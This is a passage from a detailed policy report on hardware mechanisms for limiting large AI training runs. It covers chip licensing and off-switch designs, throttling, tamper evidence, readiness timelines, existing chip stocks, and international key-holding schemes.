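The identity number stops an owner from using one licence on thousands of chips, and the serial number stops the owner from using it twice on the same chip. Switching the chip off erases whatever remains of the current licence. Saving the remaining count would require memory that the chip can update but the owner can't.

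### What the firmware design needs from a chip

Petrie considers two hardware features essential. The chip must verify its firmware and reject older versions, or the owner could install firmware that has no licensing. It also needs protected permanent memory for its identity number and its record of used licences. The chip would also benefit from attestation of the firmware version and the licences used, duplicate meters that can check each other, and protection against tampering.

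Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 has both essential features, but Petrie could not tell how much of its protected memory is free. He guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of unused bits, each of which can change only once. If each licence used one bit, 100 bits would allow 100 licences, and each would have to last at least 18 days to cover five years. A chip with no unused bits could instead generate a request containing random data each time it starts, and wait for the regulator to sign it.

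In 2024, Petrie thought a manufacturer could build a proof of concept in about three months and a sturdier version in six. He expected this to be simpler than building the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, because the chip would not have to tell one kind of computation from another. He hoped for deployment within a year, followed by a more secure hardware version in two to four years.

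An advantage of firmware is that owners could install it on chips already in use. Petrie suggests that governments could compel them to, or make it a condition of easy approval for future purchases. The manufacturer could also make it a condition of the warranty. These measures would not influence smugglers, whose existing chips would keep working without a licence as long as they kept their old firmware.

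### Thousands of switches in one chip

The firmware design relies on a few central checks, and defeating one of them might unlock the whole chip. Petrie's 2025 design instead spreads the checks over thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block controls a simple but essential function, such as adding numbers or routing data, and needs its own licence. To use the chip without permission, someone would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control.

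To get a licence, a block generates a random number, which the owner passes to the authority. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number. The block checks the signature and increases its usage allowance. The table tracks one block, using an invented licence for five operations.

| Event | Allowance afterwards |
|---|---|
| The owner switches the chip on | 0 (blocked) |
| The first licence arrives | 5 |
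| The block performs three operations | 2 |
| The second licence arrives | 7 |
| The block performs seven operations | 0 (blocked) |
| The owner submits the second licence again | 0 (the block now expects a different number) |

A real licence would cover far more operations. The allowance starts at zero whenever the power comes on, so a chip that has been unplugged needs new licences before it can do anything. The block doesn't need to keep a record of used licences, because it requests each new one with a fresh random number.

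The random numbers are 128 bits long. If a million chips had 10,000 blocks each and every block received two licences a day, the authority would sign about 36 trillion licences in five years. The chance that a new number matched any of the old ones would then be about one in 10^25. The number of signatures may cause more trouble. One renewal for the company with 100,000 chips would take a billion signatures, and O'Gara and colleagues list licensing on that scale as an open problem.

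The blocks would take up little space. The circuit that checks signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates of four transistors each, or 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would then use 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion. They would take up the same share of the chip's area only if they were packed as tightly as the rest of the chip. Petrie acknowledges that thousands of extra blocks could also complicate the chip's physical layout, and his estimate gives little idea of the engineering time needed. He presents a design on paper and reports no test chip.

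### Firmware that goes out of date

FlexHEG, the design with a second "guarantee" processor beside the AI chip, uses expiry partly to keep its rules current. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor could block the AI chip unless the owner had installed a firmware update within a set period, such as the past three months. An authorised update could change that period. The requirement would apply equally to all owners and need not involve judging them.

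Petrie and Aarne describe a way to combine firmware updates with licences. Each licence would state the oldest firmware version allowed, and the guarantee processor would block the chip if the licence had expired or the firmware was too old. An owner could still ignore a new rule until the current licence expired, so three-month licences would allow a delay of up to three months. Shorter licences would reduce the delay but make more work for every owner.

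The guarantee processor could track how long a licence lasts with a secure clock or by counting cycles. With a cycle counter, an owner could secretly leave chips idle and save their allowance for a large run later. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring usage reports to prevent this. A clock avoids the problem because time passes whether or not anyone uses the chip.

FlexHEG licences could also cover only some uses of a chip. A developer might need a licence only for very large training runs, after passing an audit, or an authority might have to sign each such run. Petrie and colleagues also see a use for licences between rival governments. If one government could prove that nobody had issued a licence for a particular set of chips, the other would know that the chips were dormant without inspecting them. However, it is much harder to prove that no licence exists than to prove that one does.

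| Design | What expires | What leaves the site | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark and Omohundro's tokens | Each token | Not specified | Chip slows or stops |
| Petrie's firmware | A licence for a number of cycles | The chip's identity number | Chip halts |
| Petrie's security blocks | An allowance in each block | A random number for each licence | Essential circuits halt |
| Petrie and colleagues' FlexHEG | Firmware, rules or a licence | Possibly nothing | Chip halts or falls back to basic rules |

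### Stopping a chip or slowing it down

Stopping the chip completely is the simplest option to design and the harshest for an honest owner whose licence is late. O'Gara and colleagues allow for a chip that keeps running at reduced capacity, but that capacity must be very low to prevent large training runs. At 1 per cent of normal speed, 30,000 chips would do the work of 300 and take about 26 years to perform 10^26 FLOP. They would still pass 10^23 FLOP, the revoked US threshold for models trained on biological data, in under ten days.

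In FlexHEG, an expired chip could fall back to a "baseline ruleset", which Petrie and colleagues compare to a bill of rights. This ruleset would always allow computation too small to be dangerous, and perhaps programs that an authority had signed as safe. Chips that only ran popular, approved models might never need a licence. The baseline would also limit how much the issuing authority could harm an owner by refusing to renew a licence.

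Petrie and Aarne find it hard to choose the baseline level. If it is too generous, the licence becomes ineffective, and if it is too strict, owners are hardly better off than with no guarantee. A security flaw in the baseline would be an even bigger problem, because owners would be entitled to stay on the baseline forever and nobody could force them to install a fix.

Both approaches slow the chip whatever it is doing. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026), with colleagues at Princeton, looked for ways to slow language models while leaving other work mostly unaffected. They proposed restricting the chip's memory system because language models depend on it heavily. Three of their four controls act on the cache, a store of recently used data that the whole chip shares. They shrink it, delay its responses or limit how much data it can deliver.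 The fourth limits access to the small, fast memory in each core.

They tested the controls in a detailed software simulation of an A100. The table shows how much performance fell when they cut each resource to an eighth of its normal level or increased the delay eightfold. A model works in two phases, first processing the user's prompt all at once and then generating its answer one token at a time.

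| Control | Loss when reading a prompt | Loss when writing an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller cache | 80% | 3% |
| Slower cache responses | 3% | 80% |
| Less data from the cache | 66% | 19% |
| Less access to memory in the cores | 63% | 17% |

No single control slowed both phases much, so a chip would need at least two of them. Each would need little hardware, at most about 11,000 flip-flops, the circuits that each store one bit. The settings change within one clock cycle, but performance took about 5,000 cycles to settle with the limit on memory in the cores and about 80,000 with the smaller cache. Ma and Forzani convert the second figure to about 50 milliseconds, which looks like a mistake, because 80,000 cycles at the A100's speed take 57 microseconds.

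They also ran six other programs, including graphics and scientific calculations. The controls slowed these far less than they slowed the language models, except for one scientific program that also relies on memory in the cores. Switching off whole cores, however, slowed nearly everything. A weather service would have reason to prefer the more selective throttling to a complete stop.

These results are useful for comparing controls, but they come from a simulated chip that was running models, not training them. Training involves large matrix multiplications similar to those used to read a prompt, so a smaller cache might slow it too, though nobody has shown this. Even an 80 per cent loss of speed would be a weak limit on training, because it would stretch a 97-day run to 16 months, which a determined owner might accept.

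Ma and Forzani designed the throttle mainly for a model that misbehaves while in use, and they do not specify what would trigger it. If the trigger came from outside the chip, the chip's owner could try to block it, as with any signal to switch off. To work against such an owner, the throttle would have to turn on by default when a licence expired.

### Intel's paid unlocking

The best commercial precedent is Intel On Demand, which locked some features of Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors until the customer paid for them. These features included special circuits for tasks such as moving and analysing data. Customers could buy a one-time licence that activated a feature or a plan that metered its use.

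It shows that a manufacturer can sell chips whose functions depend on a licence. But it faced much easier conditions than a training limit would. The processor did its ordinary work without a licence, and a one-time activation did not need renewing. A customer who defeated the lock would have gained some extra features, whereas defeating a training limit could unlock a whole cluster.

Intel seems to have abandoned the scheme, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial Software Defined Silicon initiative*, which reports that the company archived the public code in November 2025 and that software support and documentation have disappeared. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* notes that the newer Xeon 6 processors don't have it and that the idea was unpopular. Neither report blames a technical failure. The episode suggests that customers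 dislike paying to unlock hardware they already own, and they would probably dislike a licence for the entire chip even more. Manufacturers would adopt one only if the law required it or if they were rewarded, for example with permission to sell to countries that export controls now exclude.

### Lost connections and faulty blocks

Most owners would never break a rule, so they would be the ones most affected by the system's failures. If a data centre loses its connection, its chips will keep working until their licences run out. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so that the owner has time to restore contact, use a satellite link, or carry the licence files on a storage device. With the firmware design, the owner could also keep a few spare licences on each chip.

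A power cut would be harder to handle. In the embedded design, every block returns to zero when the power goes off, so a data centre that lost power and its connection together could not restart until someone delivered new licences. The firmware design would lose only the current licence and could restart with a spare. Losing every copy of the authority's signing keys would be even worse, because it would disable all the chips permanently. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places.

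The embedded design also has a reliability problem, because one block that stops working when it shouldn't could spoil the whole chip's calculations. The 29,000 chips in the worked example would contain 290 million blocks. If each block had a one-in-ten-million chance of failing on a given day, 29 chips would fail every day. The same cluster would already have about 14 hardware failures a day at the rate Meta recorded during its long training run, so the blocks would roughly triple the total. If the chance were one in a billion, the blocks would add about two failures a week, a barely noticeable increase.

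Petrie thinks manufacturers can manage this risk with the methods they already use for other parts of a chip. That is plausible, since a modern chip contains billions of transistors that have to work. But designers usually handle a faulty part by routing work around it, and an attacker would want to route work around a working block. Designers would therefore have less freedom than usual to build in spare capacity.

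### Data centres with no outside connection

Some owners isolate their chips from all outside networks to protect secrets. Licensing can still work for these chips, because a licence is only a small file. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests delivering it on physical media, with people carrying renewal requests if necessary. In the firmware design, the owner could email the chips' identity numbers from another computer. Petrie and Aarne suggest installing data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction, so that licences could enter often without letting any data out.

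The embedded design needs a two-way connection, because the authority must receive a new random number from each block before it can sign. Petrie estimates the outgoing data at about 10 KB and accepts that isolated sites may worry about leaks. If a chip had 10,000 blocks, each sending a 16-byte number, it would send 160 KB. A site with 100,000 chips would then send out 16 GB at every renewal, and because the data would be apparently random, the owner would find it difficult to confirm that it contained only the random numbers.

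The firmware design avoids this but makes it easier to stockpile licences. An owner who expected a shutdown could save licences and use them after the regulator stopped issuing more. Petrie proposes requiring attestation that the chips have used their old licences before the regulator issues new ones, but this again sends information out of the site. A licence tied to a secure clock might suit isolated sites best, because it expires on a fixed date and needs no report, but the owner must not be able to slow or stop the clock.

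### A licence holder who trains something forbidden

An ordinary operating licence controls who may use a chip, but not what they compute with it. The chip works normally for anyone whose licence is valid, and clock cycles pass in the same way whether it is forecasting the weather, answering customers or training a forbidden model.

The authority can respond to a violation by refusing the next licence, but it first has to detect the violation through inspections, whistleblowers or some of the checks on code and computation that other designs provide. Tying renewal to audited training records would punish an owner who failed to prove compliance, but the auditor would still have to judge what the chips had done.

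An owner may finish a forbidden run before the authority refuses to renew its licence. The company with 100,000 chips performs about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day, so a three-month licence would cover about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for three runs at its permitted total. A licence of 8.2 days would cover 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The most computation an owner can do between renewals therefore grows with both the length of the licence and the number of chips.

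*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes setting the allowance in FLOP, so that a run above a certain size could continue only with a renewed licence. Ansari notes that the H100's existing counters could support such a limit if manufacturers added logic to enforce it. But a FLOP allowance for each chip, like a meter on each chip, doesn't identify which work belongs to which run.

Licences could become more specific. Petrie suggests that future security blocks might accept licences for one particular model or an approved program, and FlexHEG could require a signature for each large run. Both would bring back the problem of recognising what a program does. A simple licence avoids this problem because the chip doesn't have to identify what it is running. That might be enough in an emergency in which governments wanted all large training to stop, since they could refuse every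 renewal and sort out the exceptions afterwards. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls licensing a "pause button" for this reason.

### The three test cases

Of the controls described so far, licensing is the most useful against the theft of 30,000 chips. The thief can't apply for renewals without posing as a legitimate owner, and the authority can refuse to renew licences for the stolen chips' identity numbers without knowing where the chips are. How much computing the thief could do before the licences ran out would depend on the design. Chips with security blocks would lose their whole allowance when unplugged. With the firmware design, one unused licence of 8.2 days on each chip would allow about 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's threshold. FlexHEG chips stolen just after a three-month update could perform 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP if nothing else restricted them, which is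 nearly enough for a 10^26 FLOP run. These figures all assume that the thief can't defeat the hardware.

The company with 100,000 chips would reach its permitted 10^26 FLOP on the 29th day, but its licence would still be valid, so its chips would keep running. The authority could issue only enough cycles for 29 days, but the chips would then stop all work, including running finished models. If the company used some of the cycles for other purposes, its permitted run would end early. Short licences would at least limit the excess once an inspector noticed it. With 8.2-day licences and no spares, the company could add at most 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP after the authority decided to stop renewing.

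Each of the thirty sites could apply for licences for its 1,000 chips and give a believable reason without revealing that it was working with the others. But the authority would have a record of every chip that was still working and who had asked to use it, which would help an investigator look for common owners. If the investigator found one, the authority could refuse all thirty renewals at once. The authority would lose this advantage if a baseline ruleset exempted clusters of 1,000 chips, because the sites would never need to apply.

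## How tamper-resistant the hardware must be, and how long it would take to build

All four controls fail if the chip's owner can defeat the hardware. Most hardware security protects the owner, but O'Gara and colleagues point out that here the owner may be the attacker, with plenty of spare chips to practise on.

According to Shavit, hardware security specialists generally accept that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can undermine its attestation and firmware checks. Designers can therefore aim only to make an attack expensive, slow or easy to discover. How much tamper resistance a chip needs depends on who owns it.

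### Who might attack the chips

CNAS distinguishes three settings by how much attackers will spend and how much they fear discovery.

- In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very anxious to avoid discovery. An example would be a cloud company that has to report large training runs. It might use a convenient loophole, but it wouldn't set up a laboratory to attack its own chips.
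- In a covertly adversarial setting, attackers will spend a lot but still don't want to get caught. Petrie and Aarne give the example of Volkswagen, where dozens of employees took part in changes that let cars falsely pass emissions tests. A government secretly breaking a treaty would also belong here, perhaps with hundreds of specialists at work.
- In an openly adversarial setting, attackers will spend a great deal and don't care who knows. A state might publicly abandon a treaty and put thousands of engineers to work on unlocking its chips.

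Ansari also uses three categories, but sorts attackers by their resources. Commercial actors would mostly look for flaws in software and rules. Well-funded non-state groups could also attack some chips physically. States have specialised laboratories and might be able to tamper with chips before delivery.

The two schemes often disagree about the same opponent, as the table shows for the three test cases and two kinds of state.

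| Opponent | Setting in CNAS | Category in Ansari |
|---|---|---|
| Company with 100,000 chips and a permit | Minimally or covertly adversarial | Commercial |
| Owners of the thirty sites | Covertly adversarial | Commercial or non-state |
| Thief with 30,000 chips | Openly adversarial | Non-state, unless a state is behind the theft |
| State secretly breaking a treaty | Covertly adversarial | State |
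| State openly leaving a treaty | Openly adversarial | State |

Hardware that shows traces of tampering could deter a state bound by a treaty, which has a reason to hide its tampering, but not a thief, who doesn't. When choosing hardware, this difference seems to matter more than money, though a thief may have far less of it than a state.

### One chip at a time, or all at once

Petrie and Aarne list several kinds of weakness. The firmware may have flaws, or the rules may not cover what they were meant to forbid. Owners may physically tamper with the chips or change a cluster's connections without declaring it. Someone may hide a weakness in the hardware during design or manufacture, or steal the keys that authorise its use.

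Some of these weaknesses would be much more useful than others to someone who wants to train a large model. A firmware flaw might let an attacker unlock every chip with one program, but an attacker normally has to repeat a physical attack on each chip. Stealing a model might require breaking into only one chip, while a 100-day training run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 29,000 H100s. If each chip took a technician one week (an invented figure), unlocking them all would take about 560 years of work.

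Ansari concludes that attacking thousands of chips individually would be economically implausible even for a state. He is more worried that a state could compromise the supply chain, because one hidden weakness could affect a whole production run. Petrie and Aarne are less confident that physical protection would stop a state. They think a state that was no longer trying to hide could attack chips systematically, at a speed that would depend on its equipment, costs and success rate. Nobody appears to have published those figures for an AI chip, so it is hard to say who is right.

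The supply chain is also difficult to defend. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) examines existing countermeasures from design to manufacture, finds none sufficient alone, and recommends several layers of defence. The complexity of modern chips makes it harder for attackers to find a security feature, but O'Gara and colleagues note that it also makes it harder for defenders to find anything an attacker has hidden. Under a treaty, the governments subject to the controls might help design them, giving each a chance to add a weakness.

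### Evidence of tampering, with inspections

Tamper-evident hardware leaves lasting signs of interference that an inspector can find quickly and cheaply, but it doesn't prevent the interference. Tamper-proof hardware is meant to prevent interference, or to disable the chip when someone attempts it. O'Gara and colleagues use "tamper-proof" only for hardware that no relevant attacker has the skills and budget to defeat. They call hardware "tamper-resistant" if it would stop some of those attackers but not all.

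The case for requiring only that hardware reveal tampering, rather than prevent it, starts with Shavit's observation that most physical attacks damage the chip in ways that are nearly impossible to hide. Inspectors could choose chips at random and examine them on site or at a neutral location. They would confirm each chip's serial number, then check whether anyone had tampered with its record-keeping or its firmware checks.

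The hardware doesn't have to reveal every attack. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* uses a model from cryptography, by Aumann and Lindell, in which cheating doesn't pay if:

chance of getting caught × cost of getting caught > expected gain

Large training runs make the first term high. Suppose the company with 100,000 chips secretly unlocked 29,000 of them to train an extra model. If inspectors examined ten chips at random, they would have a 97 per cent chance of picking at least one unlocked chip. If they recognised tampering only half the time, their chance of catching the company would fall to 79 per cent, but examining 20 chips would raise it to 96 per cent. A mediocre seal can therefore be good enough if inspectors check more chips. But no number of inspections would help if the tampering left no trace. The company might also report the unlocked chips as lost, a possibility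 that Petrie and Aarne raise, so inspectors would need an accurate count and could tolerate few missing chips.

Tamper-evident enclosures should also be easier to build, since they probably need no battery or self-destruct mechanism. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting the seals and round-the-clock cameras that inspectors use to monitor nuclear material. Some Cold War seals were apparently breakable, but Petrie and Aarne think defeating the seals on a large share of a data centre's chips without detection would be difficult.

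CNAS thinks tamper evidence may be enough where occasional inspections are possible. Ansari agrees, and compares this approach to the International Atomic Energy Agency's handling of nuclear material. He wants tampering to cost companies and non-state groups more than compliance, and to be detectable when a state does it. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, relies even less on the chip. Guards, access controls and inspections would ensure that the monitoring devices were correctly installed and wired, and nobody would need to examine the silicon in depth. This could work with existing chips, but it would only verify what they do and wouldn't stop a forbidden training run.

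The Biological Weapons Convention is an unconvincing precedent. Petrie and Aarne say that inspections under it made secret violations harder, but the convention has no standing inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a very large secret weapons programme for years after signing it. The nuclear comparison is better, though it depends on countries admitting inspectors and on someone acting when the inspectors find a violation.

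### Hardware that could withstand a state

Evidence of tampering does little to stop an owner who doesn't mind being caught. If a state with 100,000 chips expelled the inspectors and unlocked its hardware, it could perform 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. Other governments would know about the violation but would have less than a month to respond.

Petrie and Aarne distinguish claims about what an owner has already done, which tamper evidence can support, from promises that chips will remain limited. Such a promise is credible only if an enclosure permanently disables the chips before an attacker can take control, so the FlexHEG design includes one.

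The best precedents are small processors that protect cryptographic keys. The top rating in FIPS 140, an American security standard, is level 4, which covers resistance to physical attack. As of April 2025, IBM and Private Machines were selling a total of four devices with that rating. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. The two companies publish little about how the protections work, and Petrie and Aarne don't know whether they would withstand a state-backed attack.

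An AI chip would be much harder to enclose in the same way. It draws hundreds of watts, so the enclosure must let heat out, and fast data connections also have to pass through it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports only limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice. Much of the research concerns low-power devices such as smart cards, and O'Gara and colleagues note that nobody has extensively tested the known protections on chips like those used for AI training.

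Sensors that detect an intrusion need power even when the chip is unplugged, perhaps including during shipment. Deriving a secret key from tiny manufacturing variations in the enclosure could protect the chip without a battery. Opening the enclosure would change those variations, so the chip could no longer reproduce the key it needs.

False alarms would also be expensive. If each chip's enclosure wrongly detected an intrusion once every 100 years, a cluster of 29,000 chips would have about 290 false alarms a year, each of which could permanently destroy a working chip. Data-centre operators might prefer less sensitive detectors, but those would be easier for an attacker to get past. Enclosures would also make it harder for technicians to replace faulty parts.

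The embedded off-switch design spreads thousands of small blocks across the chip, so it does not rely on one enclosure. But Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block leave enough room for protection against physical attacks, judging by the space such protection takes in smart cards and payment terminals. FlexHEG can concentrate its defences in one place, but a failure there might expose everything inside.

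The case for hardware that resists tampering, rather than only revealing it, is sound, because evidence of tampering can't deter an opponent willing to tamper openly. But no published test shows that anyone can build an AI chip that resists such an opponent. CNAS suggests starting with a public prize for finding weaknesses in the security features of current AI chips, which would be an inexpensive way to learn how far those chips fall short.

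### How ready each control is

Ansari's taxonomy is the most systematic attempt to compare how ready the controls are. He reviewed the literature on governing AI chips from 2022 to 2026, along with relevant engineering research, and combined overlapping proposals into 20 mechanisms. He then rated each on a four-level scale, adapted from the nine-point "technology readiness" scale that engineers use.

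- "Currently deployable" means that working prototypes or production systems exist.
- "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research.
- "Requires R&D" covers plausible ideas without working prototypes.
- "Speculative" ideas have no clear route to implementation.

Where sources disagreed, he chose the more cautious rating. His categories don't match the four training controls exactly, and he has no general entry for chips that block unapproved programs, so the table gives the closest entries.

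| Control | Closest entry in Ansari | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster size | Limits built into chips | Speculative |
| Cluster size | Limits in outside infrastructure | Near-term |
| Approved code | Attestation with commercial features | Near-term |
| Approved code | Attestation that resists a determined owner | Requires R&D |
| Approved code | Training runs that need several parties' signatures | Speculative |
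| Computation | FLOP counting on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Data | Proof of how a developer trained a model | Requires R&D |
| Expiring permission | Off-switches and licences enforced by hardware | Requires R&D |

Every version that would enforce a limit inside the chip is rated "requires R&D" or lower. Ansari also finds that the mechanisms most useful for an international treaty tend to be the least developed.

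These ratings are one author's reading of published work. He tested no hardware and didn't formally survey experts, and he acknowledges that companies or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret. Some of his evidence was out of date. He wrote in April 2026 that Nvidia's confidential computing didn't yet support work across several chips, but Nvidia had described such a mode in August 2025. His rating for built-in cluster limits seems harsh, since a fixed restriction on connections seems simpler to build than a FLOP count shared by thousands of chips. The broad ranking is still useful, but readers shouldn't rely much on the difference between neighbouring levels.

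### Published timelines

CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading chip companies could take between 18 months and four years to achieve adequate hardware security. Ansari cites the same research for the estimate that the chips would then take another four years to become widespread enough. Petrie and Aarne separately estimate one to four years to add the features to all leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace older ones in the most advanced AI development. The table shows what both estimates would mean if serious work began in January 2027.

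| Estimate | Development | Spread | Total | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, as cited by Ansari | 1.5–4 years | 4 years | 5.5–8 years | Mid-2032 to early 2035 |
| Petrie and Aarne | 1–4 years | 2.7–3.9 years | 3.7–7.9 years | Late 2030 to late 2034 |

Neither estimate comes from a chip maker's schedule. Nvidia doesn't publish its design timelines, and Petrie and Aarne call their own development range rough. They wanted FlexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for a surge in data-centre construction. That no longer looks achievable, since according to Ansari nobody had manufactured FlexHEG or the embedded off-switch as of April 2026, or tested either against physical attack.

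Governments may also lose the ability to require these features. At present, they could apply such a requirement to almost every advanced chip through a few companies in allied countries. Ansari expects this advantage to erode by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions, or 2036 on optimistic ones, as other countries build their own manufacturing and distributed training improves. On the CNAS figures, even the fastest programme would finish at about the pessimistic date. The dates are rough, but they leave little room for a long delay.

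### The chips already in use

New designs would not affect chips that owners already have. Analysts count these in H100-equivalents, so a faster chip counts as several H100s. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative total at more than 15 million. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that by July the world's 60 or so largest AI data centres had the equivalent of about 12 million H100s, or roughly 27 per cent of all deployed AI computing. That implies a world total of around 44 million, though the true figure would be lower if the 12 million includes sites still under construction.

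At the rate in the worked example, 44 million H100s could in theory carry out about 1,500 training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once, each lasting 100 days. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, and Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year since 2024. If the stock doubled every nine months, it would reach about 180 million H100-equivalents in the 18 months that the fastest development programme would take.

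Rapid growth would also make old chips a smaller share of the total. If every new chip had controls after those 18 months and the doubling continued, unprotected chips would make up only about 6 per cent of the stock three years later. Petrie and Aarne rely on this effect when they estimate how soon old chips will stop being useful for the most advanced models. The effect would help much more to control who leads in AI than to enforce a fixed FLOP cap. Apart from chips that had failed or that owners had retired, the 180 million would still exist, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would still need only 29,000 of them.

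Firmware updates, such as those that would add licensing, could reach some existing chips much sooner. Concentrated ownership makes this partly practical. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If these five American companies cooperated, a regulator could cover most of the stock by dealing with them and the makers of their chips. If the other 29 per cent stayed outside the scheme, that would leave nearly 13 million H100-equivalents at the July total, still enough for hundreds of large training runs.

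A firmware update can't add seals, sensors or an enclosure to a chip that was built without them, and an owner who is hiding chips can refuse to install it. Firmware updates therefore seem suitable as an interim measure for companies that inspectors can visit, but unlikely to stop a state or a thief from evading the controls.

Petrie and Aarne also consider adding hardware to existing machines, such as a separate guarantee processor with its own enclosure. This would offer more protection than firmware alone and could be used with older chips. But an attacker might find an added part easier to separate from the AI chip than a built-in one, and someone would have to install it on millions of chips.

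### Chips from outside the allied supply chain

A rule that the US and its allies imposed on their own manufacturers wouldn't apply to Chinese ones. Huawei already makes enough Ascend AI chips that Epoch AI tracks them alongside chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. Ascend chips wouldn't have the controls built into American designs unless China chose to adopt similar controls.

For now, there don't seem to be enough of them to make the controls pointless. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10 per cent in China. Only three of the 60 or so data centres in Liang's report are Chinese. But 10 per cent of 44 million H100-equivalents would be 4.4 million, about 150 times as many as the run in the worked example needs. Chinese developers are therefore at a disadvantage in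 training the largest models, but they could far exceed a limit of 10^26 FLOP.

Experts disagree about how quickly China will catch up in chip manufacturing. Ansari cites one assessment that China is generations behind in important areas, and another that its newest chips are approaching recent Western designs. He also cites a game-theory model in which overly strict export controls speed up the growth of a rival's own chip industry. Compulsory limits on exported chips could plausibly have the same effect, since they would give foreign customers another reason to buy elsewhere.

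A treaty could cover Chinese chips if China agreed to it. A FlexHEG guarantee processor that could be fitted to existing machines might work with Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's. Guards and monitoring devices around a data centre would depend even less on who made the chips. Under either approach, China would have to declare its data centres and admit inspectors, and no American rule for chip makers could make it do so.

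## Who would hold the keys, and the dispute over kill switches

China would have good reason to refuse chips whose rules Washington could rewrite. Better hardware security wouldn't remove this worry, because whoever held the signing keys could still control a chip that resisted every attack. Under each of the four controls, someone signs the firmware, issues the licences, approves the programs or sets the cap. Even RAND's fixed set of chips, which needs no continuing permissions, runs firmware that the manufacturer signs.

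### One company, one government or several

The manufacturer is the easiest choice of key holder because it already has the firmware keys, so nobody would need to create a new institution. But a company that could switch off its customers' machines would be tempted to misuse that power for commercial gain. It must also obey its home country's courts and export rules, so a foreign buyer would have trouble distinguishing the company's control from its government's.

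A single government has clearer authority to restrict dangerous training. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers chips that need a licence from the government of the country where they operate. Such licensing would help against criminals, but Aarne and Petrie concede it would give the government much more power over individual users. If the exporting country held the keys instead, it would have the same power over foreign companies and ministries.

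Several governments could share the keys so that none could act alone. FlexHEG's designers prefer this option.

### Approval by quorum

In a k-of-n scheme, n parties each hold a key, and a chip accepts a new rule only if at least k of them have signed it. If five governments share control and the chip requires three signatures, any three can pass a rule against the wishes of the other two, or block one by refusing to sign, since only two possible signatures would remain.

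The same numbers determine how well the scheme withstands theft and loss. A thief would need three keys to forge an approval, and the governments could still approve rules if two of them lost their keys.

| Signatures required out of five | Refusals that block a rule | Keys a thief needs | Lost keys the scheme survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

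Requiring few signatures makes abuse easier, but requiring many lets one or two parties block everyone else. Petrie and colleagues proposed a quorum in 2024 but did not specify the numbers. The basic version in Aarne and Petrie requires a signature from every member of a small group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs.

Aarne and Petrie expect powerful states to insist on a veto. Under a voting system, the other members could pass a rule that slowed a type of chip used mainly in one country, so a major state would bargain for enough votes to block changes alone. If a change needs k of n votes to pass, Aarne and Petrie say a state needs n − k votes to block it, but it actually needs n − k + 1. In the five-vote example, a state with two votes could still lose to the other three. Some states might accept voting anyway, as protection against any one country becoming too powerful.

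Requiring unanimity makes it harder to respond to new dangers. The approver least worried about a risk decides whether there is a rule against it, and every additional approver slows the negotiations. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could act together as one approver.

A veto becomes more dangerous if chips lock down when their firmware expires. If the approvers couldn't agree on the next version, all the chips would stop, so one government could demand concessions in return for its signature. A government that had secretly unlocked its own chips would have even more reason to refuse, because refusing would disable everyone else's chips but not its own.

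The proposed remedy is to require fewer signatures for extending the current version than for approving a new one. With three blocs, this leaves an awkward choice:

- If one signature is enough, a bloc could agree to a stricter rule and then secretly extend the old one for its own data centres.
- If an extension takes two signatures, any two blocs could refuse together and make demands of the third.
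- If it takes all three, each bloc has its original veto back.

Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's secret key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs. This might prevent an approver from secretly signing two conflicting versions, but they leave the details to further research.

Requiring fewer signatures on an operating licence protects the chip's owner. If any one of five governments can license a chip, the chip stops only if all five refuse, so no single government can cut off the owner. But one friendly government could keep a rule-breaker's chips running.

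### Surveillance and political leverage

A control that can recognise forbidden training could also help a government find out what companies, universities or political groups are doing with their chips. Petrie and colleagues concede that FlexHEG could in principle make mass surveillance and control more efficient. They would put it only on powerful data-centre chips, not on personal devices. This offers limited reassurance, because many people's conversations with AI systems run on data-centre chips. A government could also extend rules written for dangerous models to models whose answers it disliked.

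Control over licences would give a government political leverage. An export ban stops future sales, but a licence requirement also affects chips the buyer has already paid for and come to rely on. During a trade dispute, the government holding the keys could threaten to shut down another country's AI services, and the threat alone might win concessions. A buyer would have to trust every future government of the exporting country as well as the current one.

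### China's questions about the H20

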